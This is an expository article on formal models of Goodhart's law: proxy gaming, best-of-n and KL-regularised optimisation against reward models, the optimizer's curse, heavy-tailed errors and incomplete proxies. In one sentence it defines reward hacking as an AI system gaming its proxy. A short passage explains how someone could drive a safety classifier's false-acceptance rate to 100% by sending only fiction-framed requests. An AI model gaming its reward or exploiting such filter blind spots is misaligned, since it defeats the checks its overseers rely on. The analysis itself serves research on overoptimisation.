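# Optimising against imperfect proxy metrics: formal models of gaming, and the use of learned classifiers as scorers and guards

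## What goals, proxies and optimisers are

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and try to raise in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Exam marks stand in for education, and citation counts for good science. In machine learning, a score from a trained network often stands in for the judgement of human readers. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want, at least at first. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have built formal models of what happens when someone tries hard to raise the proxy. What people actually want may keep improving, stall or get worse.

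Take an education ministry that wants children to be good at mathematics and judges schools by their average mark in a yearly exam. What the children can do is the goal, G. The average mark is the proxy, M. For each school the two differ by some amount, the discrepancy, which has the symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that

M = G + ξ.

Suppose the children at one school have an ability worth 60 marks but score 68 because they happened to practise on similar questions the week before. Their ξ is +8. At another school the ability is worth 66 but the score is 64 because flu kept some of the best pupils at home. Their ξ is −2. The ministry sees only the scores, so it rewards the weaker school, although nobody has cheated. An optimiser is anything that favours high values of M, such as the ministry or a training algorithm that adjusts a network to raise its score.

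The notation comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which explains that G may be unusable because it takes too long to compute, is hard to describe, or is unknown. For example, nobody has written down what makes a good scientist, so institutions use "impact" instead, and then need a further proxy for impact, such as citations. If ξ is independent of G, the correlation between proxy and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. If the standard deviation of ξ is a fifth of that of G, the correlation is 0.98 across all the schools, but it can be far lower among the few at the top of the table.

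### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea that proxies weaken under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Bank of England had estimated how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. After the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, the estimate for the main measure of money failed within a couple of years. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reprints a paper that Goodhart gave at a Sydney conference in July 1975 and that the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. In the paper, Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" and wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

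The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied the evaluation of social programmes, made a similar point, arguably before Goodhart, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell wrote that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart did. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a maths exam makes the marks less informative, and it may also teach less mathematics.

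The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it back through a rewording by Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, because in some of the formal models the goal keeps rising for as long as anyone optimises the proxy.

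### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant described them with small models. In each model, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly, so it acts on the metric M instead. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold.

The *regressional* mechanism requires only noise. If M is G plus random error, the schools at the top of the table are there partly because they are good and partly because they were lucky. When ability and luck are independent and follow normal distributions of equal spread, a school that scores 20 marks above the average is, on average, only 10 marks better than the average. Choosing it is still sensible, because a higher M still means a higher expected G, but the ministry should expect a smaller gain than the table shows. Manheim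 and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the *extremal* case, selection pushes M outside the range in which anyone checked its relation to G. Their example is a wind gauge. Its reading is a fair guide to the damage a wind will do up to the speed the instrument can tolerate, but above that speed it reads low. The same failure can occur when a model was too simple from the start. A straight line may fit gently curving data well enough over the observed range, and its error starts to matter only when selection moves to where the curve is steep.

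The *causal* mechanism appears when the regulator intervenes, rather than only choosing among things that already exist, as it has so far. Two exams may correlate partly because pupils with good exam technique do well in both. If a teacher trains all the pupils in technique, this changes one of the shared causes, and a mark in one exam predicts the mark in the other less well. In the extreme case, a teacher who alters the grades raises M without changing G.

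In the *adversarial* mechanism, someone else with different aims responds to the score. A common example, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. This is called gaming, which means raising the proxy by means that do not serve the goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system does it.

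An adversary can also exploit a score without tampering with it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's score is G plus an irrelevant feature X, which we can assume averages zero. The adversary wants a different quantity, H, to be high, and submits items for which H × X is large. In these items, H and X are either both well above zero or both well below it, so the items as a group do not favour H. But the regulator selects on G + X, which removes most of the items with low X and leaves mostly items with high H.

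This classification does not give quantitative predictions. It helps in choosing a remedy (a more accurate count of dead cobras would not have stopped the breeders), but a ministry could not use it to work out whether rewarding the top tenth of schools is safe and rewarding the top hundredth is not. Majka and El-Mhamdi make a similar criticism, that the scheme separates cases without fully formalising the problem. Quantitative predictions require knowing how G and ξ vary, especially how common their extreme values are, and measuring how strongly the proxy is being optimised.

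### How to measure optimisation pressure

The simplest measure is the fraction selected. Rank everything by M, keep the top fraction α, and look at the average of G among what is left:

E(G | M ≥ m), where m is the score that a fraction α of the items reach.

A smaller α means more pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let α shrink towards zero, while Majka and El-Mhamdi raise the threshold m, which has the same effect. Neither approach depends on how the optimiser finds the high scorers, so the model applies to both a ministry closing schools and a program sifting designs.

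Work on language models uses two other measures, which rely on the following terms. A policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs. A language model's policy, π(y | x), is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The base policy, π₀, is the one in use before optimisation. A reward model is a function, r(x, y), that scores answer y to prompt x with a single number. Developers typically make one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). Here r is the proxy, and the goal is whatever the people were trying to judge.

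In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring answer. The model that writes the answers does not change. If no scores tie, the chosen answer outscores, on average, n/(n + 1) of the answers that model would give, so best-of-19 is about as selective as keeping the top tenth.

Training changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more frequent, while a penalty keeps it near the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one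 answer scores a point more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Mroueh also treats the version with a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. In both versions, the distance from the base policy measures the optimisation pressure.

Two ways of computing that distance matter here. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log of the ratio of new to old probability, over answers drawn from the new policy:

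KL(π‖π₀) = E over π of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Chi-squared divergence averages the squared departure of that ratio from one, over answers drawn from the base policy:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E over π₀ of ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1 )².

Both are zero when the policies agree. Chi-squared also equals the average ratio under the new policy, minus one, whereas KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. Chi-squared therefore grows much faster when the new policy favours outputs that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in a thousand times, the new policy gives it one time in ten, and the other answers keep their relative probabilities. KL is then 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.8. If the base policy gave that answer only once in a million times, KL would rise to about 1.06 and chi-squared to about 10,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds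 a training method on chi-squared divergence to avoid overoptimisation, the range in which the proxy still rises while the goal falls.

Mroueh shows that best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

| n | Average share of base answers that the winner outscores | KL, at most | Chi-squared, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
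| 10 | 91% | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.62 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 499 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They showed how far off it can be using a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-10 picks the good one almost every time, and the true KL is about 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the true KL never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat one, as tends to happen with long texts.

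Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because an answer can win only if it is among the n draws. Training has no such fixed limit, and can raise the probability of a rare answer by any factor that the reward and the penalty allow.

### What a classifier's error rates mean

The scorer is often a learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether an item belongs to a class, such as safe or unsafe. Most classifiers output a number, and the user sets a threshold that an item must reach to pass. A false acceptance is a bad item that passes, and a false rejection is a good item that fails. A stricter threshold gives fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

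Developers estimate the rates by running the classifier on a test set of labelled items that were absent from its training. Suppose the set has 1,000 bad items and 9,000 good ones, and the classifier passes 20 of the bad and rejects 450 of the good. The false acceptance rate is 2% and the false rejection rate is 5%. Of the 8,570 items that pass, 20 are bad, or about 0.2%. This share differs from both error rates because it also depends on the proportion of incoming items that are bad. If half of them were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the items that passed would be bad.

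The error rates also depend on which items the classifier receives. The 2% false acceptance rate is an average over the particular mixture of bad items in the test set. Suppose the 20 bad items that passed were all requests presented as fiction, the test set had no other bad items of that kind, and the classifier passes every such request. If someone notices this and sends only those requests, the false acceptance rate becomes 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

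If no bad item is more than k times as common among the new bad items as among the bad items the test set represents, the false acceptance rate can grow at most k-fold. A rate of 2% can therefore reach 100% when k is 50, which is the factor by which the fiction writer raised the share of fiction.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly criticise tests on fixed datasets because they miss the ways an algorithm changes its surroundings after release. They support this with a simulation of a recommender whose suggestions shift its user's preferences. A safety filter is quite different from a recommender, but it has the same problem whenever the people or models producing its inputs adjust to its verdicts. Adversarial scoring means judging items that someone has chosen, trained or altered to score well. An error rate for it has to come from test items that someone produced in the same way to beat the same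 classifier.

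## Choosing the top scorer from noisy scores

### The optimiser's curse

An employer tests 100 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Suppose ability, G, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test adds independent normal noise, ξ, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The test is unbiased, so an applicant with ability 1 would score 1 on average over many sittings. Yet the person hired has an average score of about 2.80 and an average ability of about 2.24.

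The scores have a variance of 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.80. Ability accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores. Because the distributions are normal, ability also makes up 80% of any given score on average, and the rest of the winner's score, an average of 0.56, is luck.

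Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If three projects are really worth the same and the estimates have independent normal errors, the recommended project falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten projects, the average shortfall is 1.54 standard deviations. The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

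Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume normally distributed errors. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is B, so A's error averages zero or more.

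The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three projects with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, each estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. For Δ = 1, the original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after a reader pointed out a fault in the simulation. The analyst picks the best project 73% of the time when Δ = 1 and 92% of the time when Δ = 2, but the average disappointment at Δ = 2 is still 0.21.

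Shared errors make the curse milder. Several plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the error doesn't favour any one of them. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent and the option with the higher estimate is chosen, its estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high only 50% of the time, and its average error is zero.

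### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the score, the employer has an expectation, here the average ability of applicants. The score then moves that expectation part of the way:

corrected estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

In the example, the average is 0 and w is 0.8, so a score of 2.80 becomes an estimate of 2.24. This estimate is the average ability of all applicants with that score, so it remains right on average when the employer picks someone because of the score.

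Multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the order unchanged, so the employer hires the same person. Hiring the top scorer is still worthwhile, since hiring at random would give an average ability of 0, while an employer who could see ability directly would get an average of 2.51. The correction matters when the employer compares the top scorer with someone who didn't take the test. For example, an internal candidate with a known ability of 2.5 is a better choice than an outsider who scored 2.8, whose expected ability is 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24.

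If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can also change which option is chosen. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose one of the poorly measured charities 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Taking the highest estimate among the better-measured half saved nearly twice as many lives.

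The formula gives w = 0.8 for the well-measured charities and w = 0.2 for the poorly measured ones, so a poorly measured charity needs four times the estimate to rank equally with a well-measured one. With this correction, the evaluator chose a well-measured charity 90% of the time and did better on average than under any of the simpler rules.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate these variances. As titotal points out, the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors, and good records of predicted against actual results exist mainly where the uncertainty was already small. Partly for such reasons, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, although it discounts some doubtful findings heavily. It multiplies one estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

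Retesting the winner is another way to get an unbiased score. In the employer's example, a second test with fresh noise would give the winner 2.24 on average. But if part of ξ is a lasting trait, such as exam technique, a second sitting of the same test repeats that part of the error.

### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

With normal noise, the top scorer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but choosing it still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked whether this holds for other kinds of noise, first assuming that ξ is independent of G. They track ρ_α, the correlation between G and M among the fraction α of candidates with the highest scores. Within that group, higher scorers tend to be better candidates if ρ_α is positive and worse ones if it is negative.

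Whether the candidates that pass are mostly good depends on the tail of the noise ξ, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A candidate with true quality G reaches the threshold m if ξ is at least m − G, so a bad candidate needs a larger ξ than a good one. If the larger value is much rarer, nearly every candidate that passes is good, but if it is only slightly rarer, bad candidates pass almost as often as good ones.

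The table applies this model to goal values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an overall correlation of 0.9 between goal and score. Each entry is the average goal value among those selected, which would be 0.50 without selection.

| Fraction selected | Normal discrepancy | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy (β = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
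| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

With normal noise, larger errors become increasingly rare as the threshold rises, and the goal keeps improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both G and ξ are normal, ρ_α still falls slowly to zero, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. For the employer's test, the correlation is 0.89 among all applicants, 0.53 in the top hundredth and 0.35 in the top millionth. It falls because the top scores lie close together, so the small differences between them are mostly noise. Average ability still rises, from 2.4 in the top hundredth to 4.4 in the top millionth.

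An exponential variable is memoryless, meaning that the average amount by which it exceeds a value is the same whatever the value. Once the threshold is above 1, no candidate can pass on merit alone, and raising it further cuts everyone's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad candidates who pass stays the same. Their scores keep rising, but their average goal value levels off at about 1 − ε/√12 when ε is small. (The published theorem has a different constant because it treats the variance of this goal as 1 instead of 1/12.) With a correlation of 0.9, the levelling off begins at about the top 14%.

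Under a power law, the probability density of ξ falls as x^(−β), so large values are far more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume β is above 3, which makes the variance finite. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, a candidate with G = 1 passes 5.7 times as often as one with G = 0. The ratio falls to 1.27 at a threshold of 11 and 1.025 at 101. A very high threshold therefore selects candidates almost regardless of G, and their average G returns towards 0.50.

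Within the selected group, the correlation between G and the score becomes negative. When a power-law variable exceeds x, it does so by x/(β − 2) on average, so candidates that needed more noise to pass also exceed the threshold by more on average. At a threshold of 2, passing candidates with G = 0 score 3.33 on average, while those with G = 1 score 2.67. When ε is very small, the correlation can fall to about −1/2, for β near 4.

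### How far it is safe to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case, which is to avoid selecting a fraction smaller than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. Anyone who knows ρ can apply it. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting about the top 49%, and 0.99 allows about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

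These figures are too strict even for the case they come from, because they also use a variance of 1 for the goal. With the correct variance and β = 3.5, the goal peaks at about the top 10% when the correlation is 0.9, and at about the top 3.5% when it is 0.99. Both are still modest levels of selection for such high correlations, and a best-of-100 sampler is more selective than either.

The rule also requires the goal to have an upper limit, and the discrepancy to have a power-law tail and be independent of the goal. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, there is no point at which to stop. If the goal also has a power-law tail, with density falling as g^(−γ), the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When γ is smaller than β, the goal has the heavier tail, so extreme scores come mostly from extremely good candidates and ρ_α approaches 1.

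When the discrepancy has the heavier tail, ρ_α turns negative, but this can take very strong selection. In an example with γ = 7, β = 3.5 and ε = 1/256, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a harmful effect only at about the top one in four million. Their formulas show that if γ exceeds β by less than 1, the average goal keeps growing without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the correlation is negative, because the few excellent candidates selected pull up the average. A negative correlation among top scorers is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that stronger selection is doing harm.

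For a log-normal discrepancy, which is also heavy-tailed, they have only numerical results. The goal rises, falls and then rises again in these results, but they caution that the computation may be unreliable.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. A weak school, for example, has more reason than a good one to drill its pupils for the exam. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which dependence makes the average goal of the selected candidates fall without limit as the threshold rises. The goal G takes only negative values. The discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is heavier where G is lower. Raising the threshold therefore selects a growing share of candidates from where the tail is heaviest. Checking the mean and variance of the discrepancy at each value of G would not reveal the problem.

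Their simulated recommender shows how a heavy tail could arise from feedback. An algorithm suggests items, each represented by a number. The user wants items close to a personal preference and says after each one whether the next should be higher or lower. The algorithm moves its next suggestion in that direction, by steps that shrink over time. Each item the user sees also pulls the preference towards itself. The designer's test underestimates this pull because it gives the original preference the weight of 50 past items, when the true weight is 5.

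El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm with different step sizes and compared the satisfaction predicted by the test with the true satisfaction over 100 rounds. The correlation was 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, less than 2% of the best version's true score of 56,539.

They acknowledge that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. Their satisfaction formula also makes extreme values likely, because an exact match in one round is worth 100,000 while a miss by 0.1 is worth about 100. A formula that gave near misses more credit would probably have produced a smaller loss.

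Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically, in two cases. In the first, G and ξ are normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. For a high threshold m,

E(G | M > m) ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The employer's test has a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, which gives a factor of 0.8, as before. The goal rises without limit for any covariance, even though the correlation among the top scorers again goes to zero.

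Light tails alone do not guarantee safety, which is why the condition that a is larger than b matters. If the worst schools did by far the most drilling, we might have a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The factor is then −0.25, so the average goal falls as the threshold rises, even without a heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative covariance is good for the goal at a given threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a covariance c of −0.25 raises the factor from 0.8 to 1, but it also narrows the spread of the scores, so fewer candidates reach that threshold. When a fixed share of candidates is selected, a positive covariance is better. The average goal in the top hundredth is 2.52 when c is 0.25 and 2.31 when c is −0.25.

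In the second case, the goal G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The discrepancy tends to be larger for candidates with a lower G, and its overall distribution has a power-law tail, with density falling as x^(−b) (b is now an exponent). For a high threshold m, the average goal among candidates who pass is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy. As m rises, this average falls towards zero, the worst possible value, and it falls faster when b is larger and the tail is therefore lighter. With η = 1 and m = 100, the average is about 0.0001 if b is 3 and 0.000001 if b is 4.

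The apparent reversal of the earlier finding that heavier tails do more harm comes from using a fixed pass mark. At the same mark, about one in a million candidates pass when the tail is lighter, compared with one in 10,000 when it is heavier. In this model the average goal value among the top fraction α is roughly α, whatever the exponent, so a lighter tail does more harm under a fixed pass mark but makes no difference under a fixed quota.

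### Benign, weak and strong

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Goodhart's law is weak when the correlation among top scorers goes to zero, and strong when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the terms mainly by the goal's average value. The law is strong if that average goes to its minimum and weak if it stays below its maximum. They call the law benign if the correlation goes to zero but the average still goes to its maximum.

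| Case | Average goal as selection increases | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal discrepancy | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential discrepancy | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law discrepancy | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

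The third row is the most likely to confuse readers. The goal falls far below its peak, so this is overoptimisation, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions class it as weak because selection ends up no worse than choosing at random.

### What data can show about tails

Applying these results requires knowing the tail of the discrepancy ξ. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in practice people observe neither the goal G nor ξ, and they call for studies of which kinds of task produce heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how best to infer the tail from a sample, and add that the sample is often biased and that ξ may depend on G.

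Even a perfect random sample contains few extreme cases. Suppose the employer now has 100,000 applicants, and one in 10,000 has seen the questions in advance and gains 10 points. The employer checks the test by giving 1,000 random applicants a long trial that reveals their true ability. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 has seen the questions, in which case the noise looks normal and the correlation appears to be 0.89. But about ten of the 100,000 have seen them, and the top scorer is almost certainly one of the ten. The top scorer's ability therefore averages about 1.3, compared with 3.9 without the leak.

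This discrepancy has no heavy tail, since nobody gains more than 10 points. But the theorems describe what happens as α shrinks to zero. Any real selection stops at some α above zero, where a rare error of limited size can do as much damage as a heavy-tailed one.

Fitting a curve to the largest observed discrepancies helps only a little. Even if the tail follows an exact power law, the standard estimate of its exponent from the 50 largest values has a typical error of about 14%. The data also don't guarantee that the same law holds for larger discrepancies, where the selection will take place.

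It is usually better to run the trials on the top scorers. In the example, about half of the 20 highest-scoring applicants would have seen the questions, so testing those 20 would reveal a problem that 1,000 random trials would probably miss. Repeating the trials at several levels of selection shows how performance on the goal changes as selection gets stronger, much as researchers have done for reward models, and it needs no assumption about tails or independence. It does require a way to measure the goal for at least a few cases, and the results cover only the levels of selection tested. Good results for the best of 1,000 candidates do not show that the best of a million will be good.

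## When the proxy leaves out part of the goal

In the previous section's models, the optimiser chose among existing candidates and sometimes chose badly because high scores were partly due to luck. A proxy can also fail without luck if it leaves out something people want and the optimiser can divert resources from that thing. Suppose a ministry judges primary schools by their maths marks alone. School hours are limited, so a head teacher who wants higher marks can move hours from music and sport into maths. Moving the first few hours may be worthwhile, but marks are highest when music and sport get no hours at all, which few parents would want.

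*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies AI systems whose designers can specify only part of what they want. Economists have a similar model of workers whose pay depends on only some of their tasks.

### Why unseen features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility, the goal G, rises with every feature. Each state has a cost, which also rises with every feature and must not exceed a fixed limit, and each feature has a minimum value. The proxy M depends on only some of the features, the "seen" ones, and rises with each of them. The optimiser may take any route through the allowed states, provided that the proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value.

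If the world settles at such a state, every unseen feature is at its minimum. If any unseen feature, such as music, were above its minimum, cutting it slightly would lower the cost without changing the proxy, which does not include it. Spending the saving on a seen feature, such as maths, would then raise the proxy while keeping the state affordable, so the proxy could not have been at its highest value.

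The proof assumes that the features compete for the same resources. If the school had a grant that it could spend only on music, cutting music would not help maths. But the proof does not require the features the proxy measures to have any value. If people care only about health and the proxy is a step count, maximising steps still reduces health to its minimum whenever the two compete, no matter how closely they were correlated before.

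Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first as the proxy is optimised, then levels off and falls quickly. If no feature can fall below zero, true utility is highest when each feature is 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1.

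### An example with two features

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x, so the discrepancy ξ is −y. Neither feature can go below 0, and a state is affordable if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state splits the budget equally, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10. Then x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead reduces y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19. Then x and true utility are both about 4.25.

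Whether maximising the proxy does harm depends on the starting state. It lowers the value by 1.75 if the world starts at x = 3, y = 3, which is worth 6, but raises it by 0.25 if the world starts at x = 2, y = 2, which is worth 4.

The table follows the first case, assuming that the optimiser leaves y alone until the budget runs out.

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
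| Budget runs out | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Optimiser trades y for x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Optimiser trades more y for x | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first x rises without reducing y, because some of the budget is unused. After that, a small gain in x reduces y by 2^(x − y) times as much. This ratio is 1.5 when the budget runs out, 4 when x reaches 4, and 19 at the end, so most of the harm comes late. When x is 4, the proxy has reached 94% of its maximum and true utility is back where it started. True utility then falls by 1.75 as the proxy gains the last 6%.

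Starting from x = 2, y = 2, the same kind of optimiser raises true utility from 4 to 6, then reduces it to 4.25. The final state is slightly better than the starting one, but stopping earlier would have been better.

### Conditions for harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually does harm. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of all states within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the features' minimums, is compact. Compact here means that the set includes its own edges and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than u.

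They prove that incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm if and only if this condition holds. Unlimited harm means that, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, maximising the proxy leaves true utility below that level if the minimum of an unseen feature is low enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, the optimiser would push it there to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would end at about −5.7.

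Diminishing returns tend to produce this result, because each further gain in a feature the proxy includes takes more resources or adds less value. Without them, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. Neth gives an example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y and a proxy of y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximums together. Compactness fails in this example, as it should. But a proxy can still be harmful when compactness fails. With the same constraint and utility, maximising a proxy of x alone would give a true utility of 5, when 10 was possible.

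Neth has two objections to compactness. One is that it doesn't show that any harm will happen, because the minimums may be too high. The two-feature example satisfies the condition, yet an optimiser that starts at x = 2, y = 2 leaves the world better off.

The other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every feasible state is worth at least −1, and the feasible states extend downwards forever once we ignore the minimums. But proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The start at x = 3, y = 3 is still better than the state that maximises the proxy, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

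Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unseen feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy sends every unseen feature to its minimum, so it cannot reach the best states. The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance, since y is 3.32 in the best state. Minimal Balance does not imply that the world ends up worse than it started.

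*Actual Balance* does imply that. It requires that some unseen feature is now above its minimum, and that reducing it to the minimum would make the world worse than it is now, however much the other features improved. In the example, a state with y = 0 is worth at most 4.25, so *Actual Balance* holds when the starting state is worth 6 and fails when it is worth 4. The condition is easier to meet when the world is already in a better state.

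Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already shows that the unseen features end at their minimums. It is still useful because it gives people something specific to check. A ministry can ask whether parents would accept a school with no music or sport in return for maths marks, however high. That is much easier to answer than whether a set is compact. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. Neither condition shows how soon the harm comes, and under Actual Balance true utility may fall from the first step.

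Neth also measures the loss against two baselines. Compared with the best possible state, maximising the proxy in the example loses 2.40, which is the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and maximise true utility instead. Compared with the starting state, it loses 1.75 in the first case and gains 0.25 in the second.

### Proxies that include every feature

A proxy can also include every feature but give some of them the wrong weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both are still highest when satisfaction is at its lowest. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that, for any state within the budget where one feature can rise only if another falls, some proxy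 that rises with every feature leads a strong enough optimiser to that state.

They acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one. In Neth's example, moderate errors in the weights reduce true utility only slightly. With a proxy of x + 0.5y, which gives y half its proper weight, the optimiser reaches a true utility of 6.47 out of a possible 6.64. With a tenth of the proper weight, it reaches 5.05. y falls to 0, as if the proxy had left it out, only when its weight is below about a nineteenth of the proper weight. Including a feature with a rough weight is therefore much better than omitting it in this example, though the result could differ under another cost limit.

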